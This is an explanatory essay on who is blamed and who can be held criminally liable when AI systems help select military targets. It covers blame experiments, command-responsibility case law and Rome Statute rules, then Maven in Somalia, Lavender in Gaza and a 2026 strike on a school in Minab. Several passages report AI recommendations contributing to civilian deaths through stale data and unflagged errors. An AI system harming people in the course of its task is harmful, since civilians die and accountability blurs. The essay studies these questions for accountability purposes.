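Officials who follow an algorithm's advice may get less protection from blame than those who hand over the whole task. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (2024), asked Americans about a judge who gives a repeat drunk driver probation instead of prison. The driver then kills a pedestrian. In the first study, which had about 2,800 participants, following an algorithm's recommendation raised blame for the judge by about 9% of the scale compared with deciding alone, and overruling the algorithm raised it by about 6%. Participants blamed the algorithm as well as the judge. In a second study, neither following nor overruling the algorithm made a significant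 difference on average, but participants tended to blame the judge more if they thought he had followed the algorithm instead of using his own judgement.

*The algorithm let them do it, the algorithm helped them do it*, however, found that people held the human decision-maker less responsible for biased decisions in courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare if an AI had contributed. A human adviser reduced responsibility by about the same amount. The results may differ because people find it easier to believe that software made a decision biased than that it made a judge trust a drunk driver.

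Officials may rely on an algorithm to protect them from blame even if it doesn't. Ozer and colleagues describe research by Albright (2023) on bail in Kentucky, where a lenient recommendation made judges about 50% more likely to be lenient in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges expect to be blamed less for a wrong decision if the algorithm recommended it.

A leader may not need to avoid blame that has no consequences. General McKenzie called himself "fully responsible" for the Kabul strike, but the military disciplined nobody.

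### Who gains and who loses

In the strike chain, the approving officer probably risks the most blame. People may blame him a little less for having followed advice, but not if they think he let the software decide for him. If the army removed him and let the system launch strikes by itself, some of the blame would probably shift to the commander and some to the machine. The commander would be blamed more than one whose pilot had committed a crime.

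The minister and the supplier are the most likely to escape blame, because they are furthest from the event and the public may never learn what they decided. This is mostly an inference from cases like Flight 447, where news reports mentioned the manufacturer's part only after the pilots' mistakes. Most of the experiments didn't ask about anyone in these positions. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) did ask about developers as well as users, and found that whether people blamed the AI depended mostly on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine. Different audiences could therefore assign blame for the same strike differently.

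Small changes to a story can also change the result. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, asked students about a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. The students blamed an AI more than a railway worker (44 points compared with 32), whether or not the trolley was diverted. When the only way to stop the trolley was to push a man off a bridge, there was no clear difference in blame between the AI and the human. In the third study by Malle and colleagues, the gap between the human pilot and the drone shrank and was no longer significant after the researchers removed all but one mention of the word "autonomous".

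These short stories are better evidence of how people judge known facts than of whom they would blame after a real strike. The participants had lost nobody, and except in the experiments with money, their answers had no consequences for them. They also learned the facts from a neutral researcher, whereas the public would probably first hear about the baker from the defence ministry that bought the system. Elish writes that early news coverage of the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant similarly relied on press releases from the plant's managers, the governor's office and the regulator, and focused on mistakes by the operators.

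## Who can be held criminally responsible under the law of war?

Before a criminal court convicts anyone, it has to establish what that person did, what they knew and what they could have prevented. Newspaper readers can blame the officer who approved the strike on the baker without finding out what he knew.

Prosecutors can charge people who took part in a war crime, such as by ordering or approving an unlawful strike. Under command responsibility, they can also charge a superior who failed to prevent or punish a war crime by people under her command. Bo (2025) writes in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that no prosecutor had yet brought a case over war crimes committed with autonomous weapons ("AWS") or other AI-assisted targeting. Lawyers therefore have to infer how a court would treat the people involved in such strikes from cases about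 human soldiers.

### Convicting a commander who did nothing

Suppose a captain hears that his soldiers are shooting prisoners and ignores it. He shot nobody and gave no order, but a court can still convict him. To do so, it must find four things:

1. He was a superior with effective control over the soldiers.
2. The soldiers committed a crime or were about to.
3. He knew about it, or was at fault for not knowing.
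4. He failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crime or have the soldiers punished.

Courts took decades to settle on these conditions. In 1945 an American military commission in Manila tried General Tomoyuki Yamashita, whose troops had massacred civilians and killed prisoners across the Philippines. *Command responsibility in military AI contexts* (Oimann and Salatino, 2025) recounts that prosecutors presented no evidence that he had ordered the killings or known about them. Yamashita said that his communications had broken down and that he would have punished the killers if he had known. The commission sentenced him to death, and the US Supreme Court let the sentence stand, although two justices strongly dissented. A commander could apparently be hanged for crimes he had neither known about nor been able to stop, which is hard to reconcile with the control principle.

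The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required more to convict a superior in the Čelebići case, decided in 1998 and on appeal in 2001. Guards at the Čelebići prison camp in Bosnia had killed, tortured and raped Bosnian Serb detainees. The judges convicted Zdravko Mucić because he ran the camp in practice, whatever his formal title. They acquitted Zejnil Delalić, who had helped coordinate local forces but did not command the guards. They held that a superior must have effective control, meaning the material ability to prevent or punish crimes, and that even substantial influence falls short of this. The trial judges warned that it would be unjust to convict someone whose link to the crime was "absent or too remote". The appeal judges added that a superior must have had information that put him on notice, and that failing to look for such information was not enough to convict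 him.

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), sets a stricter standard for military commanders than for civilian superiors. Under Article 28, a military commander is liable if she "should have known" about the crimes, while a civilian superior is liable only if she knew or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. In the strike chain, the commander therefore can't defend herself by saying she never read the damage reports. The minister probably can, unless the court decides that she was effectively acting as a military commander.

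In 2018 the ICC made it harder to convict commanders who are far from their troops. Jean-Pierre Bemba, a militia leader who later became Congo's vice-president, had sent fighters into the Central African Republic in 2002, where they murdered, raped and looted. The court convicted him in 2016 and sentenced him to 18 years. On appeal, three of the five judges acquitted him. They found that the trial judges had convicted him partly of acts outside the charges and had misjudged what he could have done, paying too little attention to how hard it is to investigate crimes in a foreign country from a distance. They held that a commander must take reasonable measures, not every conceivable one. The other two judges thought his measures plainly inadequate.

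A commander who uses AI might make a similar argument. She can't question the software as she could question a sergeant, and she may depend on the supplier's engineers to find out what went wrong. But distance is a weaker excuse for her than for Bemba, because she can suspend a scoring system from her desk.

### Why a machine makes a poor subordinate

Command responsibility partly fits the strike chain, because the analyst and the approving officer are the commander's human subordinates. The doctrine is difficult to apply when they have done nothing criminal and the fault lies in the software, or when an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong people without anyone having approved the target.

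In *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, Spadaro (2023) argues that the law can't treat a machine as the subordinate that command responsibility requires. In the Bemba case, the ICC's trial judges listed signs of effective control, such as the power to give orders and to withdraw, discipline and promote forces. A commander can withdraw a drone, but she can't discipline or promote it. Being able to withdraw it doesn't make it a subordinate, because she can also withdraw an ordinary weapon such as a howitzer.

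Soldiers also have common sense and basic morality, and fear of punishment may restrain them when their training fails. Machines have none of these. A commander can't punish a machine or send it to court, so Spadaro concludes that the commander lacks the effective control that the doctrine requires. That conclusion is open to question because the trial judges defined effective control as the ability to prevent crimes, repress them *or* report them to the authorities. A commander can often prevent a machine's next attack by switching it off.

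A bigger obstacle is that there may be no crime for anyone to answer for. Suppose an operator launches an autonomous weapon against an airfield and it destroys a school bus instead. A war crime requires a guilty mind, which the weapon doesn't have. The operator doesn't have one either if he had no reason to expect the weapon to hit the bus. His superior then can't be held responsible for a subordinate's crime, however badly she supervised him, because no subordinate committed one.

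In another Yugoslav case, foreign volunteers fought alongside the Bosnian general Enver Hadžihasanović's corps and committed crimes. The appeal judges ruled that he did not have effective control over them, even though his corps may have benefited from their help and no one else had authority over them. This suggests that releasing a weapon nobody can control or recall would make a commander harder to convict under this doctrine, and prosecutors would have to charge her with releasing it instead.

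It is also hard to say what a commander "should have known" about software. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) notes that commanders often lack the technical expertise to anticipate how an autonomous system will behave in combat. Many must already exercise command responsibility for target recommendations from AI systems they did not build, according to an essay on an Australian Army website. But ignorance is a weaker excuse if the commander had a duty to learn. Spadaro thinks the law already implies such a duty, because nobody can take constant care to spare civilians with a weapon they do not understand.

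### Proposals to stretch the doctrine

Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, would apply command responsibility to autonomous weapons. As Spadaro reports their argument, a commander has enough control if she can direct a weapon, limit where it operates and withdraw it. They also think it is enough for the weapon to carry out the criminal act, such as an attack on civilians, even without a guilty mind.

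If a soldier with a severe mental illness starts killing villagers, a court might excuse him, but it could still convict an officer who knew about the killings and didn't stop them. Buchan and Tsagourias treat the machine much like that soldier. Spadaro replies that such excuses are exceptions for people, who can normally be guilty, whereas a machine never can be.

*Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) proposes that judges recognise AI systems as "digital subordinates", including systems that only recommend targets. Courts could then treat developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders, as well as military officers. This would reach people whom the law now mostly misses, but it would greatly weaken the requirement of effective control. A procurement officer who bought the software two years ago can't stop a strike today, and under the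 Čelebići judgment even substantial influence over the strike would not meet that requirement.

The Rome Statute may also prevent courts from treating a computer program as a commander's subordinate. Article 22 forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy and requires them to resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused. Supporters could answer that Article 28 only sets out a way of being responsible for a crime and does not define one. A commander on trial could still fairly object that she had no notice that a program might count as her subordinate.

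States could avoid that complaint by amending the treaty. Spadaro doubts they should, because the new rule would make whoever was nominally in charge liable for a machine's attacks even if no human had committed a crime. That would bring the law closer to the standard used to convict Yamashita.

Oimann and Salatino approach the question through psychology. They support the analogy by citing soldiers' attachment to their robots and Kneer and Christen's finding that people blame both the machine and the general who sends it. They also cite an experiment in which commanders felt more responsible when giving orders to a robot than to a person. Against the analogy, they cite evidence that giving orders weakens the sense of agency, and they worry that leaders might use machines to escape punishment.

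They conclude that these concerns should not rule out the analogy. A court shouldn't acquit a commander because she doesn't feel responsible. Yamashita's conviction was controversial because of doubts about his control and knowledge, not his feelings. They are right, but the same reasoning limits how much their evidence for the analogy can show. Even if soldiers hold funerals for robots, that gives a court no reason to treat robots as soldiers. In the earlier *Why Command Responsibility May (not) Be a Solution to Address Responsibility Gaps*, Oimann also thought the analogy worth considering, although lawyers devised the doctrine for relations between people.

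Like Simpson and Müller, they separate responsibility for using a machine from responsibility for what it does. They think a commander clearly has the first, but that the second never fully transfers to her. But if her fault was using a machine she knew to be dangerous, a court can ask whether she committed a crime herself, without treating the machine as her subordinate.

### People who launch or approve a strike

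A person who fires a missile at civilians can't shift responsibility to the missile. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler applies the same reasoning to algorithms, arguing that intent belongs to the people who authorise a weapon's use, so the weapon itself needs none. Prosecutors then have to prove what those people intended, which is difficult when the accused relied on software.

Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires both intent and knowledge unless another rule provides otherwise. A person intends a consequence if she means to cause it or is aware that it will happen "in the ordinary course of events". In 2014, in the case of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader who had used child soldiers, the ICC's appeal judges interpreted this as virtual certainty. Applied to the officer who approved the strike on the baker, the different states of mind look like this:

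| What the officer thinks | State of mind | Enough for a war crime? |
|---|---|---|
| He knows that the baker is a civilian and wants him dead | Purpose | Yes |
| He wants to destroy the phone and knows that the civilian holding it will die | Virtual certainty | Yes, under Article 30's general rule |
| He suspects that the number has changed hands but approves the strike anyway | Recklessness | Disputed |
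| He never considers that the number might have changed hands, though he should have | Negligence | No |

The dispute over recklessness matters most for AI, because people who use an imperfect system usually know it might be wrong but not whether it is wrong in a particular case. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, makes it a serious crime to attack civilians "wilfully". The Red Cross's commentary on the treaty says this includes recklessness, and the Yugoslav tribunal agreed when it convicted Stanislav Galić, a general who had besieged Sarajevo. The Rome Statute instead punishes people who "intentionally" direct attacks against civilians, and many lawyers think this excludes recklessness. Different courts may therefore reach different verdicts on the same officer.

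A rule that requires certainty gives officers a reason not to check the evidence. Reading the phone records might make an officer doubt the recommendation, and if he leaves them unopened he can say he had no doubts. But soldiers almost never have complete information, and a loose definition of recklessness could turn reasonable risks into war crimes. A court could guard against this by convicting only people who knowingly took a serious risk that the situation did not justify.

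Bo expects the law to move in this direction. As machines do more of the target-finding, people will mostly supervise, so their failures will be failures to intervene. She thinks courts will then ask which risks a person could foresee and understand. Scharf and Bazzy, who call AI systems "digital co-perpetrators", propose something similar. They would hold people liable as accomplices for knowingly relying on AI in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely. They reject strict liability, which would convict people without fault. But unless courts accept recklessness, knowing that a system makes unlawful deaths more likely would not be enough for liability, because it falls short of virtual certainty.

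The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller thinks critics exaggerate the gap in criminal responsibility that AI creates. Under current law, a soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank doesn't commit a war crime. Heller thinks AI's gap is worrying only if AI causes more deaths for which no one is criminally responsible than human soldiers do. Bo accepts that the existing gap is real but not that it is inevitable. She also doubts that anyone can separate human errors from machine errors, since people choose the data that train the software and the software then influences what people decide.

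Heller's comparison works well for a single mistake, but a flawed scoring system can repeat a mistake in hundreds of files, which gives its users many more chances to notice the pattern. Once they have noticed it, they can't honestly describe further deaths from that mistake as accidents.

### The duty to take precautions

Under Additional Protocol I, those who plan or decide on an attack must first do everything feasible to check that the target is not civilian. They must choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible, and they must not attack if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States has not ratified the protocol but supports many of its provisions (Miller, 2021, *Command Responsibility*).

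An officer with 20 seconds can feasibly check almost nothing, but the duty to check also applies to the people who planned the attack. If they could have given him 20 minutes and the phone records but chose not to, they may have breached that duty even though he didn't.

Spadaro explains that failing to take precautions is not in itself an international crime, although it can make the state responsible. It becomes criminal only when it is part of a more serious violation, such as deliberately attacking civilians or launching an attack knowing it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. In both cases, the court must consider what the person knew. Military courts can often punish less serious faults. American military law, for example, makes it an offence to neglect one's duty through simple carelessness.

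### "The system recommended it"

Relying on software does not give an officer the defence of superior orders, even if he feels that he was following instructions. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the order must come from a government or a superior, and software is neither. The defence also applies only if the person had a legal obligation to obey the order, he did not know that it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. An approving officer has no legal obligation to obey a recommendation, since his job is to decide whether to accept it.

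If the commander had ordered her officers to approve everyone who scored above 80, the officer could invoke *her* order as a defence. He would still have to show that he did not know the order was unlawful and that it was not manifestly unlawful. A court might well find an order to approve killings without looking at the files manifestly unlawful.

The recommendation can also help the officer by supporting his claim that he believed the baker was a fighter. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excuses a person if it means he lacked the required state of mind. A court will probably believe the officer if the system had a good record and nothing in the file suggested a problem. But if he had just read that a fifth of the system's recent recommendations were wrong, the recommendation counts against him, because it shows that he relied on a system he knew to be unreliable.

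Judges may have better evidence on this point than in older cases. An officer's reasoning leaves few traces, but software can record which files he opened and for how long. Filler argues that such records can strengthen accountability, although someone still has to use them to judge the officer. If the log shows that he approved the baker's file after four seconds and never opened the phone records, he will struggle to claim that he weighed the evidence.

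Filler's own standard is much stricter than criminal law. He compares trusting an algorithm without question to ordering fire on an unverified report. He also points out that the US Navy can remove a captain if her ship collides with another while she is asleep in her cabin. But the navy can do this without proving intent, which a criminal court would have to prove before sending her to prison.

### The baker's death in three versions

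Suppose first that everyone ignores a known error rate. By the sixth week, damage reports show that one in five people killed on the system's recommendation was a civilian, four times the rate the minister had accepted. The commander and the approving officer both read the reports. The commander orders the strikes to continue at the same pace, and the officer approves the strike on the baker.

On these figures, the chance that the baker was a civilian was 20%, far from virtual certainty. But if errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 21 strikes will target a civilian is over 99% (1 − 0.8²¹). A prosecutor could argue that the commander was virtually certain to kill civilians, even though she couldn't know which ones. Her lawyers would reply that she aimed every strike at a fighter, and that expecting mistakes is different from intentionally attacking civilians. The Rome Statute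 does not clearly settle this, and states have not agreed on what error rate would make a weapon unlawful in itself, as Bo notes.

A court that accepts recklessness as sufficient could convict both of them more easily. The officer would then have committed a crime, so the commander could also be liable as his superior for failing to stop him. If she had hidden the reports from him, he would probably have committed no crime, so she could not be held liable as his superior. Article 25 partly closes this loophole by covering people who commit a crime through someone else, even an innocent person. But prosecutors would still have to prove that she had a guilty mind.

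Now suppose the failure was unforeseeable. The system has worked well for months, and the army has tested it in the region. Overnight, a phone company reassigns a block of old numbers without telling anyone, and the baker receives one that belonged to a fighter. The officer spends 20 minutes on the file, finds nothing wrong and approves the strike. Nobody is criminally responsible, because the officer made an honest mistake and the commander had no warning. The law would treat the baker's death much like one caused by a reliable missile that malfunctions.

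Responsibility for the next strike is different if the army discovers the cause of the error. Spadaro argues that a first malfunction puts both the operators and their superiors on notice. The commander may have to suspend the system until engineers have fixed it. If she lets her officers keep using phone data they all know is wrong, she can no longer call the result unforeseeable. To convict her as a superior, a court would still have to find that one of her officers had the required state of mind.

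In the third version, the approval was negligent. The officer had 20 minutes and the phone records, but he never opened them because he wanted to finish his shift. They would have shown that the number changed hands last spring. He believed that the baker was a fighter. He deserves blame, but the ICC would almost certainly acquit him because he did not intend to kill a civilian or know that he was doing so. His own army could charge him with neglecting his duty.

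If the officer committed no international crime, the commander can't be liable for failing to prevent one. A commander can be punished for negligence under Article 28, because it covers crimes she should have known about, but only if someone below her did something worse than be negligent. If everyone in the chain is merely careless, no one is liable under this doctrine.

People further from the strike would be even harder to convict in any of the three versions. The data engineer knew that relatives shared phones, but Article 25 punishes people who provide the means for a crime only if they do so "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and the engineer wanted the system to find fighters. The engineer may also have finished the work before the war began, when the law of war did not yet apply to it. The ICC can't try the supplier, because it has jurisdiction only over human beings. The minister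 could be liable as a civilian superior if she received clear evidence of crimes and ignored it, but a test report that predicts honest errors isn't evidence of crimes.

### When the state is responsible

A state can be responsible for the baker's death even if no court convicts anyone. Under Article 25, the rules on individual guilt do not affect the responsibility of states, and Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for everything its armed forces do in violation of the protocol. Nobody has to prove that a particular soldier had a guilty mind. If the officer was careless, the state broke its duty to take precautions, because he failed to check the records when he had time. If the numbers had been reassigned, the state may have broken no rule, since the duty requires only feasible precautions.

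The baker's country could demand an apology or compensation. The International Court of Justice could decide the claim if both countries accepted its jurisdiction, but the baker's relatives could not bring a case there themselves.

State responsibility suits cases in which many people made small mistakes, because a court can attribute their combined conduct to the state without having to establish who made which mistake. The government could therefore lose the case, apologise and pay the family out of taxes without revealing which officer left the phone records unopened.

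## Who answered for AI-assisted strikes in Somalia, Gaza and Iran?

A court can judge what an officer knew only if someone identifies the officer and finds out what he saw. Armed forces have reportedly used AI to find targets in Somalia, Gaza and Iran, and the public knows few of these facts in any of the three cases.

| | Somalia, 2017–2019 | Gaza, from 2023 | Minab in Iran, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
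| What the AI did | Marked people and vehicles in drone video | Scored people and proposed buildings as targets | Reportedly recommended a school as a target |
| Who approved strikes | Unnamed US commanders | Unnamed Israeli officers | Unnamed US commanders |
| Time for review | Unknown | About 20 seconds per person, according to officers | Unknown for the school |
| Civilian harm | At least 79 deaths in two years; AI's share unknown | Many thousands of deaths; AI's share unknown | At least 157 deaths |
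| Official inquiry | Into some strikes, but not into the AI | None published into the AI | Unpublished US inquiry; UN findings |
| Known punishments | None | None for relying on AI | None |

### Somalia: more strikes and looser rules

Project Maven is the Pentagon's programme for using AI to find targets. Its early software marked objects in drone video for people to look at. The US military introduced the software at Baledogle air base in Somalia in December 2017, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation that draws on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Engineers had trained it on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Colin Carroll, who led the integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars.

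Airwars compared the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the main figures, which can be used to calculate the deaths per strike.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
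| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the extra civilian deaths came from extra strikes. If the number of deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 extra deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but with so few strikes, a rise of that size could easily be due to chance.

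Maven may still have partly contributed to the extra strikes, since software that finds more targets gives commanders more to attack. But shortly before Maven arrived, President Donald Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that no civilians would be hurt. Looser rules could have produced both more strikes and more deaths per strike without any AI, and the comparison can't separate their effect from Maven's.

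The investigation acknowledges that other factors contributed. Its title in The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is accurate but makes it easy to assume that AI was the cause. The investigation concludes more carefully that there is no evidence for the claim that Maven reduced harm. This lack of evidence doesn't show that Maven failed to help, because the looser rules could have hidden a benefit.

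Comparing strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not would give better evidence, but nobody outside the military can do this because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Air Force Times reports that, according to Pentagon figures published in 2024, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather.

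### A car in Syria and a student in Iraq

The same investigation describes one deadly strike in which Maven's role is known, although it happened in Syria. In October 2019, American special forces were raiding the home of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The strike killed two farm workers on their way home from an olive press, and their friend Barakat lost his right arm.

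Maven may have correctly detected a vehicle, leaving people to decide whether it was a threat. But without the software they might never have noticed it, so AI can contribute to a wrongful death even when its output is correct. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. The public learned of Maven's part in the attack only when Manson's book came out in 2026.

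The military has sometimes been more open. In February 2024, an American official said that Maven had helped identify targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria. According to Airwars, this was the first time the US military had said so publicly about individual strikes. The military later admitted one civilian casualty in the Iraqi strikes and said it had contacted the victim's family. Airwars identified him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The military can therefore acknowledge both the use of AI and a civilian's death, but these disclosures don't establish whether the AI contributed to the death or who approved the strike.

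### A mother and child near El Buur

In Somalia, the US military was slow to admit killing any civilians. On 1 April 2018, four months after Maven arrived, an American drone strike near the town of El Buur killed Luul Dahir Mohamed and her young daughter Mariam. The next day US Africa Command, which ran the campaign, announced that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. The Intercept (2019) reports that the command admitted the two deaths a year later. It is not publicly known whether Maven contributed to the strike.

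By early 2020, the command had acknowledged no other civilian casualties from hundreds of airstrikes and raids over more than a decade. But its internal documents, obtained by The Intercept (2020), listed seven reports of American and allied attacks in the first half of 2019 that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians.

A military investigation of the El Buur strike acknowledged that a woman and a child had died but found that the people involved had followed standard procedures, according to Pulitzer Center (2023). By Thompson's reasoning, the inquiry should then have turned to whoever designed the procedures. Luul's relatives had never seen the investigation. When a reporter met them in Mogadishu years after the strike, the Pentagon had not yet contacted them to apologise or offer money, according to The Nation's *The US Military Ignores and Neglects the Civilian Victims*.

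In 2025, Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026). Without them, it is hard for outsiders to repeat the Airwars comparison for the newer AI systems the military may be using in Somalia.

### Gaza: twenty seconds and a list of names

The main evidence on Gaza comes from people who say they approved the targets. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. They described a system called Lavender, which scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At one point it had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. A separate system, the Gospel, proposed buildings to attack.

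The officers said that about two weeks into the war, the army let them adopt Lavender's lists without checking why the system had chosen each name. Intelligence staff had first checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90% of them correct. Once the lists were approved, the army expected officers to treat them much like orders. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and described his role as little more than a stamp of approval. The main check was whether the target was a man.

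At that speed, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it were not militants. The army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, so 3,700 is not an estimate of how many people it killed by mistake. The true number of errors on the list could be higher. The officers said that the length of the list depended on where the army set the cut-off score, and an error rate measured with a high cut-off is weak evidence of the rate with a lower one.

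Some of the reported errors closely resemble the baker's case. Lavender sometimes marked people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, or who used a phone that had once belonged to one. An officer who only confirms that the target is a man cannot notice either mistake.

The officers also described decisions unrelated to the software's accuracy. In the first weeks of the war, they said, the army permitted strikes that would kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. It often bombed the targets at home, using another system that signalled when they had arrived. Even if Lavender had never misidentified anyone, this policy would have killed many bystanders. People set the limit on civilian deaths and also decided that a 10% error rate was good enough.

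### Israel's denial

The Israeli military rejected much of this account. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the military could attack. It said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and the army's own rules, and it denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

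The broadest part of this denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by an Israeli colonel who led AI work in the intelligence corps. The Guardian reported in April 2024 that he had described using machine learning to find unknown members of armed groups from data about known ones, and had said the army used such a tool in Gaza in 2021. He also said that people made the final decisions, so the lecture doesn't confirm that officers spent only 20 seconds on each target.

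The two accounts of human review may both be true. An army can require its analysts to verify every target and still give them a workload that makes this impossible. The interviews are then evidence of how some officers carried out the review that the written rule required. Six unnamed people can't show how common the practice was, but their accounts are detailed enough to justify asking for the system's logs.

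The Israeli military has been much more open about the Gospel. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that an AI system had produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 war, whereas the army had previously found about 50 a year in Gaza. The faster pace doesn't prove that the targets were worse, but each would have received less attention if the number of people reviewing them did not grow in proportion.

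Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 33,000 deaths by early April 2024, without separating fighters from civilians. Nobody outside the army can tell how many of those deaths followed a recommendation from Lavender or the Gospel. No officer is publicly known to have been punished for relying on either system.

The Israeli army can identify and punish officers quickly when it wants to. On 1 April 2024, Israeli drones killed seven workers from the aid group World Central Kitchen, including British, Australian and Polish citizens, whose governments demanded answers. Four days later, the army announced that it had dismissed two officers and reprimanded three commanders. There is no public evidence that AI selected those targets.

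### Minab: a school on an old list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school had just told parents to collect their children because the war had started. Airwars (2026) has identified 157 dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13. Iranian officials first gave a toll of 168, but a local prosecutor revised it to 156 in April.

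The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. An Amnesty International analysis of satellite images found that the building had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016 (cited in Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*).

American targeting records did not keep up with changes at the school in Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter post hostile to the Trump administration, summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. By 2018, satellite images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. One analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database.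 In the strike chain, the data engineer knew that phones changed hands, but the analyst did not. In Minab, someone reportedly did write down information that could have saved the children, but the people choosing targets didn't see it.

Other safeguards had weakened. Bloomberg's sources said the Pentagon had cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%. At Central Command, which covers the region, the team had shrunk from ten people to one, and none of these specialists reviewed the school before the strike. The military hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. That pace shows how much pressure there was to finish the lists, but not how long anyone spent on the school, because many teams were working at once.

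### Did AI contribute to the Minab strike?

No official finding on whether it did has been published. In March 2026, the US opened a formal investigation after a preliminary assessment found it at fault. Michigan Public (2026) reported that investigators would interview everyone involved, from the planners to those who carried out the strike. Investigators also examined whether AI was to blame, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. The newspaper reported that Claude, Anthropic's language model, worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not directly create targets.

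Early reports mostly blamed people. The title of Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* summed up its sources' view in March. Reviewers with old information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared older satellite images with current ones.

In September, Bloomberg's sources described a larger role for AI. By then Maven had grown from software that marks objects in video into the Maven Smart System, a platform built by Palantir that combines intelligence and helps staff plan strikes. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's findings that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Bloomberg also reported that staff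 used Maven to do in minutes what had taken hours in earlier wars, and that some trusted its recommendations too much.

Some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the school. If so, automation bias led them into an error of omission. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that rechecks the intelligence for errors people have missed.

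If the staff's expectation and Palantir's statement are reported accurately, each side thought checking the data was the other's job. That would be a failure of responsibility even if the software worked as its makers intended.

CNN's reporting complicates this account. Three sources told CNN that the military had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The warnings were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. It is unclear whether anyone who approved the strike saw a warning about the school in particular. If they did, ignoring that warning was a bigger problem than trusting a machine.

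Credible reports say that reliance on AI contributed to the strike, but this has not been officially confirmed. The newsletter's headline, "Pentagon Blames AI", overstates the evidence. The reports do not suggest that AI caused the original error, since the record was out of date before Maven used it. No one outside the investigation knows whether the military would have hit the school without Maven.

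The Minab error might have happened without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA mistook it for a Yugoslav military supply office. American databases had not recorded that the embassy had moved. No AI was involved, and the CIA later dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. Slower work on the Minab list might have given somebody time to look at a recent photograph, but people can also miss this kind of error without AI, as they did in Belgrade.

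David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October 2026 that he believed a human had made the final decision. That fits everything Bloomberg reported, because a person can make the final decision and still rely on a bad recommendation.

### What the United Nations found

Outside investigators have focused on the state's conduct. In September 2026, a UN fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime in Minab. It concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and was not hit by a stray missile or in an attack on the base next door, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

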